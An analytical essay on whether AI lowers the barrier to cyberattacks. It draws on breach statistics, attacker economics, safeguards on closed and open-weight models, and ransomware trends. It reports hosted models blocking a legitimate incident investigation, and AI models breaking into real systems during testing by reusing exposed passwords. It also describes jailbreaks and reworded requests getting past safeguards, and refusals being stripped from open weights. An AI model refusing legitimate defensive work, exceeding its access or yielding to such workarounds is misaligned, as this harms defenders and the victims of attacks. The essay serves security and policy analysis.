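The models in this study are more than a year old, and newer ones would presumably do better. Defenders also have new options, such as *WebMaze*, which plants traps in a website's real pages and leads AI-based scanners into fake ones. Its designers report that this worked against three such scanners on 12 web applications. A traditional scanner that can't follow a sequence of steps wouldn't get far enough into the fake pages to waste much time there.

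### How breaches begin

Two large yearly reports show which weaknesses attackers use. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, most from the year to October 2025. *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on investigations conducted in 2025 by Mandiant, a security company owned by Google.

| How the attacker got in | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
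| Exploiting a flaw | 31% | 32% |
| Stolen or misused passwords | 13% | 9% |
| Deceiving someone | 16% phishing, 6% invented stories | 11% by voice, 6% by email |
| Using another attacker's earlier break-in | – | 10% |

Exploited software flaws overtook passwords as attackers' most common way in for the first time in the 19 years of Verizon's report. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) explains that the breaches happened before the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws, so that surge does not explain the change. Verizon blames slow patching. Organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of those attackers are known to use, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43, partly because the typical organisation had 50% more of these flaws to deal with.

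Weak passwords can stay in place for months, and attackers don't need a frontier model to use them. Resolving half of the weak passwords and badly set permissions that Verizon's contributors found in outside suppliers' cloud accounts took almost eight months.

Some of these break-ins did not rely on easy weaknesses. The flaws Mandiant most often saw attackers exploit were zero-days in business servers connected to the internet. At least four groups probably used one of these, in SAP software, before SAP published a fix in April 2025, and another six used it afterwards. Installing updates promptly would have protected an organisation only from the later six.

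*M-Trends 2026*, a summary by the head of Mandiant's consulting business (Kutscher, 2026), puts the average time to exploit a flaw at minus seven days, meaning a week before the fix is released. Quick patching may still help with most flaws, because the average can be negative even if attackers exploit most of them after the fix. For example, if attackers exploit nine flaws ten days after the fix and a tenth 160 days before it, the average is minus seven days, but quick patching would help with nine of the ten.

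Criminal groups that break into networks also pass the access to other groups much faster than they used to. The typical handover time fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group often installs the second group's software during the break-in. Of the ransomware attacks that Mandiant investigated, 30% began with an earlier break-in by someone else, twice the share in 2024. People who want to extort a company therefore don't have to be able to break into it, with or without AI.

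Neither report attributes much of this to AI. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches resulted directly from AI, and that the vast majority of successful intrusions still came from human and systemic failures. Verizon did find attackers using AI widely, with the median attacker seeking its help for 15 techniques. But most of the malicious software they developed this way did what existing programs already did. The typical technique had 55 known examples, and under 2.5% of Verizon's observations involved techniques with one known example or none.

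This supports the researchers who think attacks were already easy, at least up to late 2025. AI may still have made a difference, since an attacker who can produce familiar software faster can attack more often. Whether attacking more often is worthwhile depends on how much each attack costs and brings in.

### When an attack pays

Herley's article starts from a puzzle. Most people ignore most security advice, yet most of them come to little harm. His answer is that attackers have costs, and an attack makes money only if

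chance of success × gain from a success > cost per target

The smallest gain that makes an attack worthwhile is its cost divided by its chance of success. The chance has to be an average over all targets, including those where the attack fails, and the cost has to include finding victims and turning access into money.

Sanabria describes research by the consulting firm NorForge on criminals with almost no skill. They used a freely available agent program and left its control panels open to anyone on the internet. Some gave it little instruction beyond finding credit cards or cryptocurrency, and it found both, mostly by exploiting basic mistakes in how websites were built. The attacks cost $4.17 per target and about $50 per success, so about one in 12 succeeded.

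We can compare that agent with two alternatives, whose prices and success rates are invented. One is a better model that succeeds twice as often but costs four times as much. The other is a skilled person who costs $60 an hour, spends an hour on each target and succeeds on one in three. The budget for each is $1,000, the same as the whole budget of RAND's amateur.

| | Cheap agent | Better model | Skilled person |
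|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per target | $4.17 | $16.68 | $60 |
| Chance of success | 1 in 12 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 3 |
| Targets attacked | about 240 | about 60 | 16 |
| Expected successes | 20 | 10 | about 5 |
| Smallest gain worth attacking for | $50 | $100 | $180 |

The cheap agent is the worst of the three at breaking in, but it gets into the most systems. It also makes smaller victims worth attacking. A business from which an attacker could expect to get $75 would be worth attacking with the cheap agent, but not with the better model or a skilled person.

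The result depends on having enough easy targets. If there were only 24, the cheap agent would break into two of them for $100, and the better model would break into four for $400. The better model would then be more profitable for an attacker who expected to make more than $150 from each extra victim.

The ARTEMIS results fit this pattern. The version that came second cost about $590 to run for ten hours and produced nine correct reports. For slightly less, an attacker could run the $18-an-hour version for ten hours on each of three similar networks and expect about 18 correct reports in total. The three runs would also have a higher combined score on the study's own measure, about 160 compared with about 95. But the attacker would have more false reports to sort through, which takes either skill or more money.

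Uber's attackers were in the same position, with over 100,000 ways into companies but time for only two. The lone professional on RAND's scale could have had an agent try about 2,400 of those ways in for $10,000, at $4.17 each. An agent might not have exploited Uber's data as well as the two criminals did, but it would have reached many companies they never looked at.

The table leaves out the cost of turning a break-in into money. If that took $500 worth of work per victim, the smallest worthwhile gain would be $550 with the cheap agent and $680 with the skilled person. The skilled person's figure would then be about a quarter higher than the agent's, instead of more than three times as high. Herley thought getting the money out was the hardest step. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need accomplices to pass the money on in an irreversible form, and those accomplices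 are harder to find than passwords. He cites a network of infected computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 and apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million.

### Attacks that once needed a person

Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* divides attacks into scalable ones, such as spam, which take almost the same effort however many victims there are, and targeted ones, such as researching someone's life to guess their password, which take some effort for each victim. Scalable attacks reach far more people, so a targeted attacker can compete only by finding victims who are worth much more than average.

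An agent doesn't quite make targeted attacks scalable, because at $4.17 per target, attacking twice as many still costs twice as much. But the cost is low enough that the attacker no longer needs rich victims. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) expected attackers to use this in two ways. Ransomware could read each victim's files and base the demand on them, instead of demanding the same thing from everyone. Attackers could also search for thousands of easy flaws in programs with thousands of users, where they used to look for one difficult flaw in a program with millions. A thousand flaws in separate programs with a thousand users each together expose as many people as one flaw in a program with a million users.

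This would remove a protection that small software products have had until now, which is that hardly anyone competent had a reason to examine them.

When attempts cost less, attackers can also be less accurate in choosing victims. In one of Herley's examples, one target in 10,000 would be profitable, and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed. The attacker must then find a visible sign that is 500 times more common among profitable targets than among the rest, and such signs are rare. If attempts cost so little that one success in 1,000 was enough, the sign would need to be only ten times more common. Even a crude sign, such as the popularity of a company's website, might be enough.

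Attackers who break in for fun or revenge don't need to make a profit, but a cheap agent still gives them more attempts for $1,000.

### Why attackers kept using old exploits

If attackers tried every flaw available to them, AI could add little except speed. In practice they used very few. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, cite earlier findings that mass attacks on the web used about 100 of the 50,000 flaws in public databases. They explain this with a simple idea, that attackers avoid work. Building an exploit costs a lot once, and using it again costs almost nothing, so attackers put off building another until the old one stops paying. Leaving aside how gains shrink over time, a new exploit is worthwhile only if

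extra machines it opens × expected income from each > cost of building it

A second exploit for the same version of a program gives an attacker access to hardly any more machines, because the first already works on nearly all machines running that version. The model therefore predicts that mass attackers will use one exploit per version and keep it for a long time. Allodi and Massacci (2015), in *The Work-Averse Attacker Model*, had found that a typical exploit lasted two years before another replaced it. The later study used records of attacks on more than a million computers running Symantec's security software, and found that two attacks 1,000 days apart on the same kind of computer used the same exploit about 20% of the time.

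In one exception, attackers used two different flaws in the same version of Internet Explorer, which the model predicts they wouldn't bother to do. The second exploit was the first one with its code rearranged and its variables renamed, so it took almost no effort to make.

AI could make that exception much more common. Suppose a new exploit would open 5,000 more machines, each worth $1 to the attacker. Nobody would spend months of expert work on it for $5,000. But the attacker would make a profit if the exploit cost about $1,000, as a Firefox exploit did with GLM-5.3. Allodi and colleagues note that in the extreme case where a new exploit costs nothing, their attacker becomes the all-powerful one that security textbooks assume, who might use any flaw at any time.

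The data from Allodi and colleagues dates from 2013, and the pattern they found was less clear for servers than for programs on people's own computers. Attackers may instead have reused exploits because very few people could write new ones. The researchers doubt this because many sellers were competing in the criminal markets. Both explanations lead to similar predictions about AI, because a model that can build exploits easily would help attackers who lack skill as well as those who don't want to do the work.

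Verizon's figures suggest that this hadn't happened by late 2025, when attackers were still mostly using AI to repeat familiar techniques. Work-averse attackers would do that for as long as those techniques kept working. If it does happen, some existing security advice will become dangerous. Allodi and colleagues suggested that a company unable to update a program could often get by with blocking the one flaw that mass attackers were using, since those attackers would probably ignore the program's other flaws. That advice is safe only while attackers would spend more on a second exploit than they would earn from it.

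## Whether safeguards and limited release keep capable models out of reach

Cheap exploits help only those attackers who can get a model that builds them. Developers try to prevent criminal use by training models to refuse harmful requests, monitoring how customers use them, checking customers' identities, and delaying or restricting release. Most of these measures depend on the developer controlling the computers that run the model.

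### What each measure can do

Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and some add filters, separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs. A refusal delays an attacker, and may end the attempt if the attacker doesn't know another way to proceed. Filters can also send a request to a weaker model instead of blocking it. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos. According to the Stimson Center, Fable 5's filters pass risky requests, including those about hacking, to the older Claude Opus 4.8. A customer who asked for an exploit might still get an answer, but from a model that is much worse at building exploits.

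Filters have to judge a request by its text, and penetration testers ask for much the same things as criminals. As an invented example, suppose that 100 of every 10,000 people who ask a model for hacking help are criminals, and that a filter stops 90% of the criminals and 10% of everyone else. It would stop 90 criminals and 990 legitimate users, so only one in 12 people stopped would be a criminal. Any filter has this problem when most of the people asking are legitimate users.

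Monitoring lets a provider look at everything a customer has done, which helps when each request looks harmless on its own. But it works slowly. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the attack on the Mexican government only after Claude had run thousands of commands on government networks.

Identity checks avoid the filter's problem by screening the customer instead of the text. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at building exploits, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Amateurs will probably find this the hardest measure to get past, because they have no organisation to register. The requirement also shuts out honest researchers who work alone, and a criminal could still get in with a stolen account.

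Checking every customer is much harder than checking a few organisations. On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Fable 5 or the related, more restricted Mythos 5. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic couldn't verify each user's nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for all customers worldwide.

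Nobody could do that to an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released four days later. The last column of this table is based on AISI's account of what developers lose when they publish a model's weights.

| Measure | Effect on a low-resource attacker | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse | Slows the attacker, who may give up | Stays in the model, but users can often remove it |
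| Filters | Block some requests or weaken the answers | Work only where a host runs them |
| Monitoring and bans | Cut the attacker off, often after some harm | Work only where a host does them |
| Identity checks | Keep out most people without an organisation | Don't apply to downloaded copies |
| Delayed or restricted release | Makes everyone wait except chosen partners | Over |
| Withdrawing the model | Ends access for everyone | Impossible |

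Most low-resource attackers depend on hosts to run released models, so a host could still limit misuse by putting a filter in front of the model. The French developer Mistral has released a small open model for this purpose. Attackers would presumably move to hosts without filters, and those running their own copies would leave the filter out.

### How much resistance testers met

AISI, a government testing body, says safeguards barely hindered its cyberattack tests of two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. V4-Pro occasionally refused a short task, but the refusals didn't last.

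GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 requests in which CAISI openly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, but none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit as an agent. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI also got no refusals from GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking tasks. The model's refusals apparently depend more on how a request is worded than on what the work could do. CAISI ran the weights on its own servers, so its results don't cover any filters on Z.ai's hosted service. The results also show only the minimum extent to which the model can be made to comply, since CAISI didn't test a copy with its refusals removed.

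Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the same hacking test on it. Because SaferAI doesn't sell models, this is good evidence that a closed model can have strong safeguards. But not all closed models do. The non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of "universal jailbreaks", inputs that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even Anthropic's safeguards had a gap. In June, three days after the release of Fable 5, Amazon told the White House that it had found a jailbreak for the model. A company that hosts its own model can fix such a gap for every customer at once.

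### Whether friction stops beginners

In theory, safeguards hinder beginners most. Skilled attackers can do a step by hand if a model refuses it, or set up an open model, while a beginner may be able to do neither. This fits the results of the university contest Tang and colleagues studied, where novices received nearly all of the refusals.

Safeguards barely hindered the best-documented unskilled attacker, a young man in Ethiopia. Uren reports that in more than 1,000 sessions, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Claude Opus 4.5 flagged nine. The attacker eventually got all of the flagged requests through. Uren concludes that a provider can't separate legitimate security work from crime without knowing what the user intends, not that safeguards are useless.

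This is one case, and it came to light because the attacker succeeded in breaking into 14 companies. Nobody would have written a report about someone who gave up after the second refusal. Both models also date from late 2025. SaferAI's trouble with Opus 4.7 suggests that Anthropic has since tightened its safeguards, although SaferAI's test was very different from the hacker's sessions.

Even if friction mostly deters beginners, it may reduce the number of attackers more than the damage they do. In an invented example with 1,000 beginners and 100 skilled attackers, each skilled attacker does ten times as much harm as a beginner. If safeguards make half of the beginners and a tenth of the skilled attackers give up, the number of attackers falls by 46% but the harm falls by only 30%. Halving the number of beginners would still be a considerable success against the teenagers and first-time hackers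 whom Schneier worries about.

Safeguards slow attackers for less time when a model is open. If one skilled person removes the refusals and posts the altered model, beginners can download it instead of doing that work themselves. They still have to run it or find a host that offers it.

Criminals also want help that safeguards are unlikely to catch. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, and that private AI agents could change that economy by helping with many tasks at once. Some of those tasks look innocent, such as translating messages or keeping accounts, and a filter that stops exploits will usually allow them. Cybercrime researchers think the business side is where most criminals struggle.

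### Z.ai's two-week delay

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that the company wanted the time to run more security checks and strengthen safeguards. Until then, only selected partners and verified users could use the most sensitive functions. Axios reports that Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws for their maintainers.

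The delay resembled Anthropic's policy for Mythos Preview on a smaller scale, but it had a fixed end. It gave partners a chance to find flaws in their own software before anyone could download the model. Stronger safeguards were less promising, since Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used the model after release. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, reported in September that simple attacks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in most attempts but failed against Claude's.

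Two weeks is also very little time for repairs. Verizon reports a median of 43 days for a complete fix, about three times as long as the delay, measured from when a fix becomes available. Some partners may have repaired their own systems in time, but most of their customers could not have.

### The case for open weights

Z.ai defended the release by arguing that an open world needs "an open shield" as well as open attack surfaces. The best example of such a shield is Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to investigate July's break-in by OpenAI's models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, full of real attack commands. Hosted models blocked the material because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. With GLM-5.2, Hugging Face did the analysis in hours instead of the usual days,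 and none of the stolen passwords in the log left the company.

This is strong evidence that blunt safeguards can hurt defenders. The investigators had to submit obviously dangerous material, while the Ethiopian attacker got past the safeguards with vague requests. It is weaker evidence that developers should publish the weights of every capable model. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advised defenders to have a suitable model ready before an attack. A developer could also approve investigators in advance, although they would then have to send their logs outside their organization.

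The benefit also goes mainly to organisations with good hardware and staff who can use it. One reader asked Hugging Face whether a small organisation that had been attacked could do the same analysis with a 27-billion-parameter model, which would fit on a gaming graphics card. Another replied that GLM-5.2 would run on four small machines, but neither reported testing this.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated and says developers shouldn't publish dangerous capabilities at all. His reason, according to The Next Web, is that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt. Both could be right about different organisations, since Hugging Face can deploy a new defensive system over a weekend, while a hospital may still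 be testing last month's updates.

In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, an April post in his newsletter Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that few attackers could afford to run a model as large as Mythos Preview. He guessed that it might need about 100 data-centre GPUs, at a total of $10,000 a day. He put the delay before open models catch up at 6 to 18 months and called it "a total blessing".

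That reassurance held for less than five months, until GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits. GLM-5.3 has only 320 billion parameters, while Lambert had assumed about eight trillion. At 4 bits per parameter, it would fit on four GPUs of the kind he had in mind, with room for working memory. At his price per GPU, they would cost about $400 a day, so RAND's amateur could afford two and a half days. The amateur would still need to know how to set up the model.

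By 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, Lambert knew of no serious attack publicly attributed to the model, according to Donweb's *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (2026). He thinks this weakens the case for a ban. It does so only slightly, because attacks with private models are hard to trace. Attacks also take time to surface; Gambit Security published its first findings on the Mexican attack about two months after it began.

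### Who gets to decide

Critics of restriction also worry about the power it gives the US government. The Stimson Center cites the June shutdown, when one government decision cut off customers worldwide. Some people suspected a political motive because the shutdown followed a public dispute between Anthropic and the government over military use of Claude. The Stimson Center expects countries that fear being cut off to turn to Chinese models. If they do, a restriction meant to reduce misuse will have moved users towards models with weaker safeguards.

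The Stimson Center's complaint that restricting models diverts effort from repairs is less well supported. Its best evidence is that the Trump administration tightened control over frontier models while proposing to cut $700 million from the US cybersecurity agency CISA for 2027. The combination is strange, but a government can both restrict models and pay for repairs, and nothing suggests that the restrictions caused the proposed cut.

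A US ban on open models wouldn't have kept GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3 from anyone, since both come from China. Lambert argues that a country that bans open models only gives up its influence over them. A June executive order set up government screening of selected frontier models for up to 30 days before release. On 5 August, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the voluntary review would leave out open models. Eight days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) described reported plans to include them. In mid-October the government still hadn't published the framework for the review, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, couldn't establish which models it covered.

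### Whether a few months is long enough

With Mythos Preview, the chosen defenders had a head start of about 143 days, from the start of Project Glasswing on 7 April to the release of GLM-5.3's weights around 28 August. If maintainers took the full 135 days that Anthropic's disclosure rules allow, any flaw Anthropic reported after 15 April could still have been unfixed when the weights came out.

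Users then have to install the fix. Verizon's median time for this is 43 days, so an organisation that took that long would have been ready by 28 August only if the maintainer had released the fix by about 16 July. Patching was already the bottleneck in May, so many fixes must have come too late for many users. Verizon's figure is for flaws that attackers were known to be using, and organisations probably take longer to install fixes that seem less urgent.

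So the head start was long enough to protect some systems, mainly those whose owners install updates automatically or within days. Browsers are a good example, and also where a powerful model helps attackers most. The delay was worthwhile for these systems, though it did much less for old servers that nobody maintains.

It may even have made that server less safe. Attackers can learn from every published fix where a flaw was, and GLM-5.3 can turn some of those hints into exploits. A programme that finds thousands of flaws produces thousands of such hints. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) predicted in April that attackers would make more use of known but unpatched flaws in the following months. Organisations that install the fixes are safer, but those that don't are at greater risk from amateurs than if nobody had found the flaws.

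## Whether attacks have become more common

If AI has made neglected systems easier for amateurs to attack, the number of attacks should eventually rise. By autumn 2026, ransomware gangs were claiming record numbers of victims, and software makers were fixing flaws faster than ever. But officials had not seen a matching rise in attacks that used those flaws, and it is hard to tell how much AI contributed to the ransomware record.

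### What a lower barrier should produce

A lower barrier to entry could bring in more attackers or let existing ones hit more victims. It could also make smaller targets worth attacking or make attacks faster. Each change should show up in different data, and each could also have other causes.

| Expected change | Data that could show it | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| More attackers | Newcomers on criminal forums, active gangs, first offenders among those arrested | Gangs splitting up or changing their names |
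| More victims | Gangs' lists of victims, police reports, insurance claims | More victims reporting attacks or refusing to pay |
| Smaller targets | The size of victims, ransom demands and insured losses | Large companies improving their defences |
| Faster attacks | Time from a flaw's disclosure to its first use, time from break-in to damage | Better monitoring, which spots early attacks sooner |

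Insurance claims help show how common attacks are because insurers hear about attacks that victims never announce. But cheap AI agents would lead attackers to target more small businesses, many of which have no cyber insurance.

Total losses are a poor measure of how many amateurs are carrying out attacks, because one theft of $2 billion adds as much to the total as 40,000 thefts of $50,000. Even a large increase in beginners' thefts from small firms could easily go unnoticed in a total that includes one major theft from a cryptocurrency exchange.

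### Newcomers on the forums

Hughes, Collier and Thomas, of the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde, looked for new attackers on the forums where beginners have traditionally learned. They searched a Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels for terms such as "Claude" and "prompt". They kept the threads started after October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, which left 97,895 threads up to 10 December 2025.

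The researchers read 3,203 of these threads. They chose 300 at random and 300 to cover the range of topics. An AI model, gpt-oss-20B, selected the other 2,603 as relevant to AI-assisted coding or hacking, but about a fifth of those were unrelated. It also labelled 106 threads as cases of someone overcoming a barrier with AI, but the researchers ignored that number because the model's detailed labels were nearly always wrong.

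The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* describes the study as an analysis of 100 million posts, but that is the size of the whole collection. The conclusions rest mostly on the threads the researchers read. One of them also read more than 20,000 further discussions, so they knew these forums well.

Hughes and colleagues found that AI had done little to bring beginners into serious hacking. Beginners got less from AI coding tools than from existing ready-made scripts. People who could already program saved some time, mostly on ordinary programming. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using a model to discover a new flaw. Models sold as "unrestricted" attracted a lot of interest but hardly any reports of success, and the apparent developers of one admitted that customers could get the same results from ChatGPT. AI had made more difference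 to spam websites, social media bots and romance scams, which were already heavily automated.

New members came to the forums to learn and also to belong to a group, which a chatbot doesn't offer.

The researchers later extended the study to 10 July 2026, bringing the total to 175,290 threads. If the two samples are comparable, the number of AI-related threads rose from about 2,600 a month to 11,000. Some of that increase may come from changes in what the Cambridge collection covered. Forum members now used Claude widely, again mostly for ordinary programming, and beginners complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. Others said they had finished a program with AI's help but complained that they couldn't make money from it. Hughes and colleagues concluded that there was still no evidence of major disruption to the hacking side of cybercrime.

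The main sample predates Claude Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and all open models that came close to them. The extended sample includes less than four weeks in which GLM-5.2 was available, and ends before Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came out.

The study covers forums that anyone can join, so it reveals little about private groups or people who keep a good method to themselves. The researchers reply that successful methods have always led to a trade in tools and guides, and they found almost no such trade for AI agents. This argument is strong for methods that are hard to use, but weaker for an agent that anyone can instruct in plain language, because its user needs a guide or a forum less. The young man in Ethiopia who breached 14 companies with vague, misspelt instructions had little reason to ask other hackers for help. The study is therefore better evidence that AI hasn't changed the criminal trade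 than that few beginners are attacking on their own.

### Lambert's prediction

Nathan Lambert argued in Interconnects in April that a model like Mythos Preview would strengthen the best attackers without "handing a nuke to every teenager". In early October he wrote that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected a clear increase in incidents, but as an acceleration of existing risks rather than a transformation of them.

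He also pointed out that people who warned about open models had made a testable prediction. If those models were going to cripple important systems, the damage should soon be visible.

Within weeks, a series of critical flaws had become public, and people were calling the month "Black October". On 30 October, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that he largely stood by his prediction but was "nervous about it". He thought he should have defined "fine" more carefully and given more credit to those in the AI safety community who had expected a period of instability. He now expected an expensive change in how the industry builds and maintains software.

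Lambert still thought some of the warnings had gone too far, including podcast host Rob Wiblin's statement in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals got Mythos Preview. Lambert also noted that an exploit is only one part of an attack. Epoch AI's Firefox exploit, for instance, works only if the attacker can get people to visit a particular web page.

His prediction is hard to test because he didn't say how much acceleration would count as a transformation. If attacks doubled in a year but used the same methods, both he and the people he was criticising could say they were right. His description of April's warnings is also a little unfair to Anthropic, which wrote that the consequences "could be severe". A large enough acceleration would fit that description.

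### Flaws disclosed and attacks carried out

Black October was mainly a wave of vulnerability disclosures. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, leaked before fixes were ready. In the same month, GitLab, which many organisations use to store and manage their code, had two flaws with the highest possible severity score. Customers who had installed the fixes of 12 October needed another update about ten days later, according to eSecurity Planet's *GitLab Patches Second 10.0 RCE Flaw in October, Forcing Another Security Update* (2026).

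The security company Palo Alto Networks later found attackers using the PHP flaws against management pages that its customers had left open to the internet (The Hacker News, *Attackers Exploit PHP2Shell Flaws in Internet-Exposed Palo Alto Networks Management Interfaces*, 2026). Leaving such pages exposed also let an attacker into more than 600 firewalls earlier in the year. Unlike in that case, a good password may not help against a flaw that lets attackers in without logging in.

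Even a single attack can be hard to classify. Arghire (2026), in *Max-Severity GitLab Vulnerability Exploited Against Alpine Linux*, reports that hackers exploited a GitLab flaw against Alpine Linux, a project that maintains a free operating system. The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026) calls the same event an attempt. Alpine rebuilt the server afterwards and found that updating GitLab alone had not removed the flaw. People counting breaches might disagree about whether to include this attack.

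More disclosures don't necessarily mean more attacks. When a maintainer finds a flaw and users install the fix, attackers can no longer use that flaw against them. Attackers have also tended to use only a tiny fraction of known flaws. If the number of known flaws triples and attackers still use only as many as before, the share they use falls by two-thirds and their victims are no worse off.

The danger is that attackers will be able to use more exploits as they become easier to produce. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that by September software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates for months, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that by early November the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand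 flaws in one month, but experts had still not seen exploitation rise to match. Black October produced real attacks, but not immediately as many as the number of flaws might suggest.

### Record ransomware claims

Ransomware attacks have reached a high level. The research site Comparitech counted 2,627 claimed attacks between July and September 2026, more than in any earlier quarter (Coker, 2026, *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks*). Another count for the same three months was almost 3,000 (Palmer, 2026, *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy*). The security company NCC counted 1,073 victims in August alone, the highest monthly total of the year so far (Palmer, 2026, *Ransomware Attacks Reach Record High for 2026*).

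Counts like Comparitech's rely on the gangs' own claims. Gangs can exaggerate, and they usually name victims who haven't paid in order to put pressure on them. The number of claims can therefore rise because fewer victims pay, even if the number of attacks stays the same. For example, a gang that attacks 1,000 companies and names only those that refuse to pay will name 600 if 40% pay, and 800, a third more, if only 20% pay.

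Victims may well have become less willing to pay. *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* (Davison, 2026), an article on a study by the security company Check Point, reports that several well-known organisations rejected large demands during the quarter. The study also found record numbers of victims.

Check Point's study contains the best sign of new attackers. More gangs claimed victims than before, and the ten largest accounted for less than half of the activity, the lowest share on record. An influx of small newcomers would produce this pattern, but so would the break-up of a few large gangs. If ten people leave one gang and start five others, the number of gangs rises by five without adding any attackers. To tell these explanations apart, investigators would have to find out whether the people in the new gangs had carried out attacks before.

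There is less evidence on smaller targets. Sandle (2026), in *Ransomware's invisible majority*, reports a 77% increase in previously undisclosed ransomware claims and raises concern about smaller businesses. The increase could reflect a shift towards small firms, which are less likely than large ones to announce an attack, but it could also come from large companies that kept attacks quiet.

Some attacks have become faster. Arghire (2026) reports in *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure* that attackers began using a critical GitLab flaw in September, one day after its disclosure. But Flashpoint's figures show this trend going back to 2020, before capable AI agents existed, so AI can't have started it, though it may be speeding it up.

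The same question applies to the number of victims. If ransomware claims grew by 3% every quarter, every quarter would set a record, with or without AI. Faster growth than before 2025 would point to AI if it lasted and had no other obvious cause, such as the arrival of a large new gang.

GLM-5.3, the best open model for hacking, can't explain most of the quarter's record number of victims, because its weights came out around 28 August. By then, nearly two-thirds of the quarter had passed and almost all of August's 1,073 victims had been counted. Gangs also often wait before naming a victim, so many of September's names must come from earlier break-ins. Closed models and older open ones could still have contributed.

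Official counts of cyberattacks can rise for reasons unrelated to low-resource attackers. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* reports that Britain's critical infrastructure faced 200 attacks linked to hostile states between January and May, about 40 a month. The NCSC traced three-quarters of the past year's attacks on such infrastructure to states, so even a doubling of these attacks would be poor evidence that low-resource attackers had become more active.

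### The NCSC's warnings

Britain's NCSC has been forecasting a rise in attacks since January 2024, when it judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase their volume and impact over the next two years. In May 2025 it forecast more frequent and intense threats up to 2027. On 3 November 2026 its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents within months.

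The ransomware record fits the first two forecasts, but it doesn't confirm the part about AI. Horne's warning is about the near future, so the absence of a surge by November doesn't count against it. But without a surge, his evidence is mainly about what attackers could do. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of the annual review Horne was presenting, makes the more modest judgement that AI is highly likely to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without changing their goals.

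The NCSC's latest assessment, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), tells all organisations to reconsider their risks. It was published on 1 December, after AISI announced that two OpenAI models had broken through its hardest cyber range. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency thinks it is "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British company networks. Those most at risk don't meet the government's basic security standards.

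The NCSC expects such attacks to be detectable, but detection helps only if somebody responds in time. It also warns against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. It expects open models to reach a similar level during 2027 and says any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date.

The assessment is about capability and contains no evidence that attacks have already increased. It recommends taking systems off the internet where possible and installing fixes on the rest within hours, far faster than the median of 43 days that Verizon reported.

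### Why AI's share is hard to measure

Victims can rarely tell from their records whether an attacker used AI, and AI companies seldom learn what happened to the victims, so neither group can work out what share of attacks involved AI.

An AI agent found in a company's systems may not belong to a criminal. During the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during testing by their developers, mostly using basic methods such as reusing exposed passwords. Including these incidents in a count of AI-assisted break-ins would overstate criminal activity.

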